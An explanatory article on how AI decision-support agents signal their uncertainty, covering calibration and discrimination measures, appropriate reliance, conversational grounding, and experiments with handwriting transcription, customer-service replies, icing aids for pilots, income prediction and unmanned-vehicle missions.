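# How an AI Agent's Presentation of Its Uncertainty Shapes Human-Agent Dialogue in Decision Support

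## What an agent's uncertainty is and how its effect on people is measured

A decision support system is software that informs or advises a person who makes the final decision. Dermatologists use them to assess skin lesions, and courts use them to estimate the chance of rearrest. Increasingly, these systems are agents, which form their own advice or take their own actions in a task they share with a person. Many agents now run on large language models, so they can discuss their advice with the people who receive it.

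Some of an agent's advice is wrong. An uncertainty signal is anything the agent shows or says to indicate how likely it is to be wrong, such as a percentage, a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", a highlighted word or a question. Researchers study how these signals change what people accept, check and reject. They draw on older work about pilots and plant operators, on the psychology of conversation and on the statistics of prediction.

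Suppose a woman is thinking of buying a used car for €9,000. She sends the photographs and the listing to an agent, which replies that the price is fair. The agent is right about such questions three times in four. She can take the advice, ignore it, or spend an hour comparing other listings. If she knew which of the agent's answers were wrong, she would spend her time checking those and accept the rest. A signal of the agent's uncertainty is useful to the extent that it helps her do this, which depends on both the estimate behind the signal and how she responds to it.

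### Chance, ignorance and unclear requests

The agent may be unsure about the car for different reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world, or at least from facts that the input does not contain. For example, two cars with identical papers can sell for different sums because one seller was in a hurry, and studying the listing more closely would not remove that uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the agent's lack of knowledge, for instance because it has had data on few cars of this make.

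An agent can also be uncertain about what the buyer meant. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, call this underspecification. Their example is a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. They cite a count that found such ambiguities in 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google queries. Even an agent that knew everything about films would face this problem, because the request itself is incomplete.

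When an agent gives its confidence as a single number, ambiguity in the user's question can look like a lack of knowledge. The number is the agent's average confidence in the answer across everything the user might have meant, weighted by how likely each meaning is. For example, a buyer asks whether €9,000 is a fair price for a car. The agent is 95% sure that the price is fair from a dealer with a warranty but only 10% sure that it is fair from a private seller, and it considers the two equally likely. Its overall confidence in "fair" is then 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10, or about 53%. That figure could make the agent seem to know little about car prices, although asking who is selling the car would move it to 95% or 10%.

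Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that some uncertainty stems wholly from missing knowledge but survives any amount of further data from the usual source. For example, an agent that has learned only from petrol cars will not learn how batteries age from another million petrol cars. In Young's construction, a single observation from the region missing from the data removes the uncertainty entirely. Whether uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on where one can collect data, and the usual textbook account, that more data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, is too simple.

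Conversation further blurs the line between fixed and removable doubt. The agent cannot remove its doubt about the buyer's meaning using only what she has typed so far, but it could by asking her. Kirchhof and colleagues, following the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, conclude that the label reflects which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce. It therefore seems safest to use the labels for the cause of a doubt and to treat its remedy separately. Distinct names for the causes are still useful because a person can insure against chance, look up a missing fact or restate an unclear request, and experimenters have begun to test whether people respond to the causes differently.

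### Where a confidence figure comes from

An agent's confidence is its estimate of the probability that a given piece of its advice is correct. There are several ways to get this estimate from a language model.

The model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to each token given those before it. Multiplying these gives a probability for the whole answer. Longer answers tend to score lower because they have more tokens (three tokens at 0.9 each give 0.73), so researchers often take the nth root, where n is the number of tokens, which in this case restores 0.9. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that such probabilities are the only confidence signal a model has by construction. Someone must still decide which tokens count as the answer.

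Another method is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its output, and count how often the answers agree. If eight out of ten answers agree, the score is 80%. With ten samples, the score can change only in steps of ten percentage points, and each additional sample requires another run.

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes such self-reports as often mis-scaled, though Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite work in which they matched accuracy better than the raw probabilities did. Different estimates can also disagree. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), which tested language models on examination questions and case descriptions, the probabilities that Qwen3-8B stated did not always fit the answer it had selected. The user usually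 sees only the text, so a good estimate inside the model helps only if the wording or display conveys it.

### Calibration and discrimination

An agent's confidence is calibrated when, among all its predictions with confidence p, the proportion of correct ones is p. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gave this definition, which most later work uses. If an agent gives 100 pieces of advice at 90% confidence and 90 are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 70 are right, it is overconfident by 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20.

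An agent uses many confidence levels, so researchers sort its advice into bins, find the gap in each and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the advice. The result is the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (advice in bin ÷ all advice) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

If the agent above also gave 100 pieces of advice at 60% confidence, and 60 of those were right, that bin would have no gap and the ECE would be ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0 = 0.10. The ECE depends somewhat on how the bins are chosen. It also doesn't show whether the agent is underconfident, which leads people to check advice that was fine, or overconfident, which leads them to miss errors.

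An agent's uncertainty signal needs calibration, but it also needs discrimination, the ability to separate correct advice from wrong advice. An agent that attaches 70% to every piece of advice and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero but no discrimination. The buyer with an hour to spare can't tell from the signal where to spend it, because every answer carries the same number.

A second agent is equally accurate but varies its confidence. Over 200 pieces of advice, it states 95% confidence for half, of which 95 are right, and 45% for the other half, of which 45 are right. Both agents are calibrated and both make 60 errors. Someone who can check only 100 answers will catch about 30 errors with the agent that always states 70%, but 55 with the second agent by checking every answer given at 45%.

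The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. If tied pairs count as half, the constant agent scores 0.5, which is no better than chance, and the varying agent scores about 0.80.

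Discrimination does not guarantee calibration either. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine a respondent who gives 100% to every correct answer and 99% to every wrong one. These scores separate correct from wrong answers perfectly, but the 99% is badly misleading. In the rheumatology test, a model called Microsoft-Decision-1 had a milder version of this problem, with an AUROC of 0.811 and an ECE of 0.331.

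Researchers disagree about whether to put calibration or discrimination first. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* relies on AUROC because the numbers a model reports may be wrong even when their order is right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense think the order alone is less useful in deployment, where the number itself has to be meaningful. One reason to favour discrimination is that a developer with a record of past answers can often correct miscalibrated numbers by rescaling them, but rescaling can't fix a signal that gives right and wrong answers the same score. Guo and colleagues found that adjusting a single parameter corrected calibration surprisingly well on most of their datasets. The buyer has no such record and no way to rescale, so she needs both calibration and discrimination.

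### Trust and reliance

An uncertainty signal may score very well on statistical measures and still leave people's decisions unchanged. To study its effect on people, researchers distinguish trust in an agent from reliance on its advice. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that the agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose. Reliance is how people act on the advice. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, and reliance by recording whether people accept, check or reject the advice.

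People can rely on a system too much or too little. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Trust alone doesn't determine whether people use a system. Operators may trust a system but have no time to engage it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, that people may also distrust a system but have to use it. A rise in a trust score is therefore weak evidence that a signal has improved anyone's decisions.

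### A yardstick made of two rates

Reliance is appropriate when people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. Overreliance is the share of wrong advice that people accept. Subtracting it from the share of correct advice they accept gives a measure that works across very different experiments. A person who accepts everything or rejects everything scores zero, and a person who accepts all the correct advice and none of the wrong advice scores 100 points.

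Reporting only one of the two rates can make a useless signal look successful. In the invented figures below, an agent advises on 100 two-option questions and is right on 75. Anyone who rejects the advice picks the other option.

| | Accepts correct advice | Accepts wrong advice | Difference | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 80% | 48% | 32 points | 73 |
| Signal that makes people warier of everything | 60% | 28% | 32 points | 63 |
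| Signal that makes people warier of wrong advice only | 80% | 28% | 52 points | 78 |
| No signal, accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 75 |

Overreliance falls from 48% to 28% with either signal, so an experimenter who measured only overreliance would see no difference between them. But the general warning does not help people tell good advice from bad, and they make ten fewer right decisions with it because most of the advice they now reject was correct.

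Both rates can also rise together, as Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) observed in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice that combined an assessment based on photographs with one based on specifications. Some participants could also see the two assessments separately. By design, the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement was no evidence of correctness. Seeing the separate assessments made people follow both correct and wrong advice more often, and left them no better at telling the two apart. This happened only when the assessments agreed, because people took agreement as proof that the advice was correct. Seeing the assessments disagree did not change their decisions. Measuring only how often people accepted correct advice would have made the display look successful.

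The yardstick does not measure accuracy, as the last row of the table shows. When an agent is usually right, accepting all its advice can produce more right decisions than a mediocre attempt to select which advice to accept. The yardstick also gives the two kinds of mistake equal weight, whereas a doctor would not weigh missing a tumour and ordering a needless biopsy equally.

A subtler problem is that people can appear to accept advice they didn't use, simply because they agree with it. Someone who answers 80% of the questions correctly without reading the advice will appear to accept 80% of the correct advice and 20% of the wrong advice, a difference of 60 points. Many experimenters therefore ask people to decide first, then show them the advice and let them revise their answers. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequence like this, and about half of the 22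 counted only cases where the person and the agent initially disagreed. Comparing the same task with and without the signal also removes much of the problem.

When people disagree with an agent, they often make the wrong choice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments, on tasks from cancer diagnosis to the detection of faked videos. People whose first answer was wrong switched to correct advice in only 34% of cases, while people whose first answer was right switched to wrong advice in 20%. The paper explains this difference of 14 percentage points with signal detection theory, which separates a person's general readiness to accept advice from their ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice, and it finds problems with both. A good uncertainty signal would have to improve that ability, not merely change how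 readily people accept advice.

### Grounding, and what makes an exchange a dialogue

Most displays of confidence only send information from the agent to the person, whereas human speakers work through doubt together. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) define grounding as the process by which two partners establish that they understand each other well enough for their purpose. In one recorded conversation they describe, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers "no". In their view, he had not managed to ask his question until she showed that she had understood it.

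Each contribution to a conversation has two phases. In the presentation phase, one partner offers an utterance. In the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood it, such as a nod, a repetition or a fitting reply. The partners need more evidence when more is at stake. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back more than 70% of the time, whereas few people would repeat gossip back to the speaker.

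Speakers also express doubt in ways that invite help. One participant, identifying an abstract figure for a partner, called it "the person ice skating that has two arms?" The questioning tone signalled uncertainty about the description and invited the partner to confirm or replace it. According to Clark and Brennan, people do this because it takes less joint effort than composing a perfect description alone.

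A bar that shows 53% beside the price of a car is a presentation with no acceptance phase. The buyer cannot ask what the 53% refers to, and the system gets no evidence that she understood it. An exchange becomes a dialogue when either partner can ask, answer, correct and confirm. The buyer could then ask why the figure is so low and learn that it depends on who is selling the car. If she replied that the seller is a dealer, the figure would rise to 95%. The medium affects how readily people will do this. A nod takes almost no effort, but a typed reply takes effort and a wait, so a chat agent's question has to be useful enough to justify both.

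People can understand advice without judging it well. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied what people typed next in real conversations with chatbots. Of 368,644 replies to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% asked for grounds or confirmation, or disputed the answer. In the rest, people carried on with the conversation. That is good evidence that they had understood, but neither of the two rates can be computed from the transcripts, because they do not establish which answers were correct. Computing the rates requires an experiment in which the right answers are known in advance.

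## A handwriting agent and a customer service desk that show confidence levels

In *The Effect of Displaying System Confidence Information*, Verame, Costanza and Ramchurn (2016) tested whether people used a simulated agent differently when it displayed its confidence. The agent turned handwritten pages into typed text, a task that suits an experiment on reliance because the researcher can check every answer. They were interested in products such as smart thermostats, which people use without training and can ignore, so their 60 participants, nearly all university students, could always switch to other paid work.

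### Handwritten pages or English grammar

The agent finished a page about every 30 seconds, played a sound and added the page to a queue. Participants could check the page against the manuscript and correct it, accept it unread, or ignore it. The pages were in Filipino, which none of the participants knew, so they had to compare letters rather than look for misspelt words. Their other task was correcting the grammar of short English paragraphs, for instance by choosing between "its" and "it's". In pilot tests, correcting a paragraph took about 20 seconds and reviewing a page took about 50.

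A researcher typed the handwritten pages in advance instead of having software read them, and planted errors, such as an "n" for an "h", to match five levels of confidence.

| Confidence shown | Average wrong characters per page |
|---|---|
| Very low | 2.3 |
| Low | 2.0 |
| Medium | 0.5 |
| High | 0 |
| Very high | 0.16 |

The top two levels are in the wrong order because the researchers distributed the errors at random. Even so, the levels separated pages that needed work from pages that rarely did. The researchers did not tell participants where the levels came from.

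A third of the participants received a flat £6. Another third earned 50p for each page without mistakes and 20p for each correct paragraph, and the last third earned 20p per page and 50p per paragraph. Those on piece rates could earn at most £10, and everyone had 30 minutes to complete up to 30 tasks. Half of each group saw the confidence levels, and the other half saw the same queue without them.

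People used the agent more when they could see its confidence. With flat pay, they completed 94 pages with the display and 50 without it. The counts were 66 and 28 when paragraphs paid more, and 194 and 184 when pages paid more. The display seems to have mattered least where people already had a good reason to use the agent, although the statistical test found no difference in the display's effect between the payment schemes.

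People who saw the confidence levels also accepted more pages unread, and they chose these pages sensibly. On average, 55% of the pages each person accepted unread had very high confidence and 30% had high confidence. In interviews, 13 of the 30 said they had accepted such pages because they felt they could rely on them. Eight people without the display also accepted pages unread, but some called it a gamble and others were running out of time.

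Yet the display did not significantly affect earnings, time per task or the share of work that was correct. Verame and colleagues suggest that people spent the time they saved unproductively, and some participants did say they preferred the harder pages for the challenge. The payment rules may be a simpler explanation, because people had little to gain from saving time by accepting pages unread. Twenty perfect pages at 50p each reach the £10 limit, and at 50 seconds a page they take about 17 minutes.

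The paper recommends that autonomous systems display their confidence so that more people use them. The experiment supports the prediction that this increases use, but greater use is only worthwhile if it leads to better results.

### Pilots in icing conditions

An earlier experiment with pilots had found better results. It concerned a computer aid that helps pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft, which can cause a stall. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, a previous study of such aids with 27 pilots, had found that pilots handled icing better with accurate advice but did worse with inaccurate advice than with no aid.

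In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), two groups of 15 instructor pilots flew 28 approaches each in a simulator. One group knew only the decision aid's overall reliability, which Price (2012) later reported as 70% in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*. The other group saw continual updates of the aid's confidence. Pilots in the second group had significantly fewer stalls from icing and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work.

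That last result may explain why confidence helped the pilots. They could see how the aircraft was responding, so they could check doubtful advice against what they saw. Price found no such benefit when people used an aid to choose a prescription drug plan. She displayed confidence as numbers, bars, pie charts, colours and faces, and none of these changed trust or performance compared with no display. She concluded that the type of decision may determine whether a confidence display is worth building.

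### Ten emails to a seller of Wi-Fi adapters

In many experiments, people choose between two options, but an agent in an office often ranks several. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) studied ranked advice in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, partly because so few experiments concern work. Their 104 participants played customer service staff at a company that sells Wi-Fi adapters. They read about the product and its faults, answered four emails without help, and then answered ten with advice from a simulated agent.

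For each of the ten emails, the agent ranked eight prewritten replies. A group of 53 people saw a decimal number beside each reply, and a group of 51 saw a traffic light. The researchers told everyone that the first-ranked reply was right 80% of the time. It was wrong for two of the ten emails. For those two, the right reply was ranked second, and the first reply had a number below 0.80 or a yellow light as a warning.

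Participants rated their task load with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on factors such as mental demand and effort, scored from 0 to 100. The average was 31.9 with lights and 27.3 with numbers, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had thought the lights might reduce the load because they were simpler, but the results did not show this. They suggest the reason is that numbers always indicate one reply, whereas two lights of the same colour leave the choice to the user.

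The displays had opposite effects on the two emails for which the agent was wrong.

| | Email VI | Email IX |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers for the first (wrong) and second (right) reply | 0.50 and 0.24 | 0.57 and 0.43 |
| Lights for the same replies | Yellow and red | Yellow and yellow |
| Correct answers with numbers | 51 of 53 (96%) | 35 of 53 (66%) |
| Correct answers with lights | 43 of 51 (84%) | 45 of 51 (88%) |

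Markus and colleagues attribute both results to the colours of the lights. On email VI, the right reply had a red light, which may have put people off it. On email IX, both replies had a yellow light, which hid the agent's higher confidence in the wrong one and prompted people to choose for themselves. A traffic light has only three colours, so its effect depends on where the designer sets the boundaries between them. If 0.24 had counted as yellow, the light would not have warned people away from the right reply to email VI.

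This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for the numbers group. They overruled the agent almost unanimously on email VI, where the wrong reply scored about twice as high as the right one, and much less often on email IX, where the scores were close. If they had simply followed the numbers, they should have overruled the agent more often when the scores were close. Email IX was probably just harder. The researchers didn't vary which emails came with wrong advice, so they couldn't separate an email's difficulty from the effect of its scores.

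Another reason for caution is that the numbers group did better on email IV (51 of 53 against 41 of 51), where the advice was right, and the researchers could not explain why. They also tested nine emails separately (everyone got the tenth right), which makes chance findings more likely. A strict correction for nine tests would require a p-value below 0.0056, and the smallest they found was 0.007.

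The two displays also gave almost equal results across all the emails combined. When the agent was right, people chose the right reply in 95% of cases with numbers and 92% with lights. When it was wrong, they chose a wrong reply in 19% of cases with numbers and 14% with lights. If all those wrong choices were the agent's first-ranked reply, people accepted correct advice more often than wrong advice by 76 percentage points with numbers and 78 with lights. Both differences are large, but people who could match emails to replies without help would score well too. The experiment had no group that saw the ranking alone, so it cannot show whether either display was better than none.

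### The agent's confidence and the person's own

To decide whether to overrule an agent, people need to know how good their own judgement is as well as how good the advice is. *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?* (Cheatle and Banks, 2026) therefore treats accurate self-assessment as a requirement for appropriate reliance. The confidence an agent displays could interfere with that self-assessment. People's confidence levels tend to converge when they make decisions together, and *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same happens between a person and an agent.

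They asked 270 people in the United States to predict from eight facts, such as age and occupation, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an agent and 40 more alone. For every question they moved a slider to give their answer and their confidence in it, from 51% to 100%. In the middle stage they did this before seeing the agent's answer, so any change in their confidence had to come from its answers to earlier questions. The agent was right on 80% of the questions, and its average confidence was 80.4%.

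The researchers also varied the agent's role. It advised some participants, worked as a partner with others, and made all the decisions for the rest while they watched. In the partner role, whichever was more confident, the person or the agent, made the decision. Within each role, half the participants learned after every question whether the answers had been right.

In the middle stage, people's confidence moved towards the agent's, and the gap between a person's average confidence and the agent's 80.4% shrank by 0.42 standard deviations. The agent's role made no detectable difference, so watching it was enough to shift people's confidence. People did not get better at the task, as their accuracy stayed at about 64% throughout. Some participants who had started out more confident than the agent became less confident, which suggests that its presence did not simply make everyone more confident.

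The shift persisted after the advice ended. In the last stage, when people again worked alone, the gap was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start. This persistence was clear only among people who received no feedback. Among those who did, the gap in the last stage did not differ significantly from the gap in the first. All three stages took place in one session of about half an hour, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasts for days. It also had no group that worked through all three stages without an agent, so practice alone may have changed people's confidence somewhat.

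The shift was in the wrong direction for most participants. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 were less confident than the agent but still more confident than their accuracy justified, and the closer they came to the agent's confidence, the worse their calibration was. The shift could help those who were more confident than the agent, but there were only 25. Before the agent appeared, more accurate people tended to be slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17). That relationship disappeared in the middle stage and did not return.

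A small calculation shows how this can spoil the decision to overrule. Suppose a woman is right on 64% of two-option questions, and she disagrees with an agent whose 75% confidence is accurate. If their errors are independent, the chance that the agent is the one who is right is

0.75 × 0.36 ÷ (0.75 × 0.36 + 0.25 × 0.64) ≈ 63%.

She should follow the agent. If she is 70% sure of her own answer and picks the answer with the higher confidence, she will do so. But if earlier advice has raised her confidence to 80% without adding to her knowledge, she will overrule the agent and be right only 37% of the time, even though the agent's confidence is perfectly calibrated.

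People do seem to weigh their own confidence in this way. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that each extra point of confidence before the advice was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting a recommendation that conflicted with the person's answer. When the agent was an adviser, Li and colleagues found that people with poorer calibration more often failed to adopt correct advice. They also adopted wrong advice less often, but their final decisions were less accurate overall. These correlations across people are modest (−0.22 for final accuracy) and do not prove that the shift caused the errors.

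*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) provides better evidence. It tried to improve people's calibration directly, which reduced the errors caused by misplaced self-confidence. People's final answers were more accurate than both their first answers and the agent's, which were 75% accurate. The gain from first to final answer was not significantly larger than without the intervention, possibly because the intervention had also improved the first answers. It therefore seems sensible to combine a confidence display with feedback on people's own accuracy, at least where the right answer becomes known soon enough.

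Similar levels of confidence are not necessarily a problem. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that learning when to rely on an agent can be more efficient if the agent's confidence lines up with the decision-maker's. The problem in the income experiment was that people's confidence no longer reflected their own accuracy.

### Must the person do better on the doubtful cases?

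A low confidence level warns people to be careful with the agent's advice, but it doesn't give them a better answer. This suggests that confidence levels help only if the person can do better than the agent on the cases where its confidence is low.

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) supports this claim. In its experiment, 72 participants made the same kind of income predictions, with equal numbers of cases from five bands of the agent's confidence. When people could see the agent's confidence, they switched to its answer more often if the confidence was above 80%, but their behaviour changed little below that. Their final accuracy did not improve. People alone were right on 65% of cases and the agent on 75%, and the agent was more accurate in every band. People already mostly agreed with the agent when its confidence was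 high, and their own answers were no better than the agent's when its confidence was low.

Some participants knew each person's marital status, which was information their version of the agent didn't have. This advantage made no significant difference, perhaps because the agent was only one percentage point less accurate without that information. Each condition had only nine people, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement.

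Whether the claim is true depends on what "helps" means, as an invented example shows. An agent is confident in 70 of 100 cases and gets 90% of those right. It is doubtful in the other 30 and gets 55% of those right. A person working alone gets 75% of the agent's confident cases right. The table gives the expected number of right decisions, first if the person gets 50% of the doubtful cases right and then if they get 70% right.

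| | Person right on 50% of doubtful cases | Person right on 70% of doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 79.5 | 79.5 |
| Person uses the agent's answer half the time, at random | 73.5 | 76.5 |
| Person uses the agent's answer only when it is confident | 78 | 84 |

In the first column the person is worse than the agent on every kind of case, yet showing the confidence level still adds 4.5 right decisions, because the person accepts good advice that they would otherwise have ignored. People often reject correct advice in practice, as the pooled data of Berger and colleagues showed. But the person and agent together still do slightly worse than the agent alone. They beat it only in the second column, where the person is better than the agent on the doubtful cases. The claim is therefore true only if the aim is to outperform the agent, not just to improve on what the person does without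 the display.

A real experiment with logic puzzles showed the more limited benefit. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 puzzles with five possible answers each. People in a pilot had solved only about 26%, barely more than by guessing. A simulated agent then gave advice, half of it correct, and described its confidence as high, medium or low. When high confidence went with correct advice or low confidence with wrong advice, people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw it, compared with 2 points when the pairing was the opposite. Accuracy was highest when the agent was both confident and right, so people gained largely by accepting answers they could not have found themselves.

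The 20 points overstate what a real agent could achieve, because Fregosi and colleagues sorted the puzzles by whether the confidence label matched the correctness of the answer, and even a well-calibrated agent is sometimes confident and wrong. They also had no condition without labels. They measured how strongly people follow a confidence label, whether or not the label is warranted.

To outperform the agent, a person has to be right where it is wrong. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a version of this condition. In its model, a person and an agent together can do better than either alone only if their knowledge does not overlap too much. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) adds that people must spot real exceptions more often than they invent them. A standard example of a real exception is a regular cinema-goer staying home with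 a broken leg, which a forecast based on past habits would miss.

The customer service staff met this condition on the two emails where the agent was wrong. They had read the product information and could judge the emails, and they gave the right reply in 174 of 208 cases. The buyer of the €9,000 car could meet it too, since she can take the car for a drive, while the agent has only the photographs and the listing. But if checking a doubtful answer takes an hour and rarely changes it, she may reasonably skip the check.

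Current systems seem to meet the condition more often on some tasks than on others. Across a range of forecasting benchmarks, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that current models' errors did not differ from people's in the way required, and that prompting the models to err differently had little effect. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found relatively few cases in which a person was right and the AI wrong, but in some datasets the errors clustered by type. In one of these datasets, human and AI errors hardly overlapped, and the paper suggests leaving technical threats to the AI and social manipulation to people.

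Advice can also reduce the difference between the two. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) recommends measuring people's accuracy separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong, because both rates can change while overall accuracy stays the same. Suppose the AI is right on 75% of cases, and people are right on 70% of those and on 50% of the rest. Their overall accuracy is 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 65%. If assistance moves the two rates to 75% and 35%, their overall accuracy is still 65%. But cases where a person is right and the AI is wrong have fallen from 12.5% to about 9% of the total, and those are the only cases in which overruling the AI can help.

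## Advice on unmanned vehicles, with reasons or with a confidence rating

A confidence level doesn't show people where the mistake in an agent's advice might be, so the agent can also display its reasoning for them to check. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) compared the two kinds of information in one experiment. Transparency here means how much of the information and reasoning behind its advice the agent shows.

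### Choosing a vehicle for each mission

The 131 participants, all undergraduates, sent unmanned vehicles to search an area. Each mission offered two vehicles, which could travel by air, land or water. The better one depended on arrival time, how easily others could detect it and fuel use. Percentages on the screen showed how much each criterion mattered. With weights of 80%, 10% and 10%, people needed to compare the vehicles on only one criterion, but with 45%, 45% and 10% they had to consider two. Rain and other conditions on the map changed a vehicle's scores only if they lay on its path.

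An agent called the Recommender named one vehicle as Plan A and the other as Plan B. Participants had 25 seconds to choose, and after each mission they learned whether they and the agent had been right. The agent was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had overlooked a relevant condition, miscalculated its effect, or both. The map and a list of alerts contained everything participants needed to catch these errors.

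The low-transparency display was a table with larger rows for the more important criteria. The high-transparency display also marked which vehicle the agent considered better on each criterion and added three bar charts of the agent's calculations. For example, if rain adds 14 minutes to a journey, a rain symbol and the added 14 minutes should appear above the bar. If the agent overlooked the rain, the symbol would be missing, and if it miscalculated, the number would be wrong. In a tenth of the missions with correct advice, the agent made an error too small to change which vehicle was better, so people couldn't just reject the advice whenever they spotted a mistake.

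Every participant completed 100 missions with each display. Of the participants, 67 saw whether the agent was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and 64 saw no rating. In training, the researchers explained that these words meant 90% and 60% confident. In every 100 missions, the agent was highly confident in 50 and correct in 45 of those, and somewhat confident in the other 50 and correct in 30. The rating was therefore perfectly calibrated, and it discriminated somewhat between correct and incorrect advice, with an AUROC of 0.70.

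### Reasons improved decisions and ratings did not

In signal detection theory, accepting correct advice is a hit and rejecting wrong advice is a correct rejection. The "Difference in acceptance" column gives the measure described earlier.

| | Hits | Correct rejections | Difference in acceptance | Time per correct decision | Trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rating, low transparency | 85% | 72% | 57 points | 11.9 s | 2.3 |
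| No rating, high transparency | 91% | 73% | 64 points | 10.7 s | 2.6 |
| Rating, low transparency | 87% | 72% | 59 points | 11.4 s | 2.5 |
| Rating, high transparency | 91% | 73% | 64 points | 10.7 s | 2.6 |

With high transparency, people made about five more correct decisions per 100 missions when the agent gave no confidence rating, and about three more when it gave one. They also reported slightly less workload. The gains in speed and trust were statistically clear only in the group without ratings. Nearly all the improvement in accuracy came from hits, and people became more willing to agree with the agent in general.

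The confidence rating had no significant overall effect on any of these measures. Tatasciore and colleagues also found no sign that the two kinds of information reinforced each other. They had thought this might happen because a low rating could prompt people to study the charts when an error was most likely.

In 20 practice missions without advice, participants chose the right vehicle about 83% of the time, which was better than the agent. They did about as well when they had advice with the low-transparency display (82% or 83%), and better with the high-transparency display (about 87%). The comparison with practice is rough because people probably improved as they went along.

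### Why a useful warning added so little

People did pay attention to the rating. When the agent was only somewhat confident, they took 12.0 seconds instead of 10.3 to make a correct decision, reported more workload and rejected more advice. The next table converts their average rates into numbers of missions.

| Per 100 missions | Highly confident | Somewhat confident |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations | 45 | 30 |
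| People accepted | 41 (91%) | 26 (87%) |
| Wrong recommendations | 5 | 20 |
| People rejected | 3 (64%) | 15 (74%) |
| Right decisions | 44 | 41 |

People with ratings made about 85 correct decisions in total, and people without them made about 84. Tatasciore and colleagues explain the similar totals by noting that the two ratings were equally common, so people's extra caution on one half of the missions offset their extra acceptance on the other. This explains why the average level of acceptance didn't change, but accuracy could still have risen, because people became more cautious on the missions where caution was more often warranted.

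The size of the shift helps to explain why accuracy rose so little. If people had treated every mission as they treated the somewhat confident ones, with 87% hits and 74% correct rejections, they would have made 0.87 × 75 + 0.74 × 25 ≈ 84 right decisions out of 100. By adjusting to the rating, they made 85. The low rating helped them reject more of the 20 wrong recommendations, but it also made them reject more of the 30 correct ones. A gain of one mission in 100 may matter financially to a fleet operator, but a comparison of two groups of about 65 people could easily miss it.

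Even perfect use of the rating would not have helped much more. Signal detection theory can estimate the best possible accuracy for someone with the participants' average ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice. Such a person would be right on about 87 missions in 100 with the best single level of caution, and about 89 with the best level for each rating. People who can check the advice themselves already have most of the information that a rating like this provides.

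The rating might have been more useful for saving time. Anyone who accepted every highly confident recommendation without checking it would have got 45 of those 50 missions right, one more than the participants got right by checking. In the handwriting experiment, people with other paid work to do used high confidence levels this way. The vehicle participants had no second task. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that this may be why their result differs from those of studies in which people had other work to do and alarms with several degrees of likelihood worked better than simple on-off alarms.

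Their paper also suggests why the pilots in icing conditions got better results. The pilots' aid was right 89% of the time when it showed high confidence, but only 25% of the time when it showed low confidence. Pilots could therefore improve their decisions by rejecting all low-confidence advice, and some reported doing so. In the vehicle task, rejecting the advice on all 50 "somewhat confident" missions would have produced 20 right decisions, compared with the 41 that people achieved by judging each case. A low rating seems most useful when it is low enough for people to reject the advice on that basis alone.

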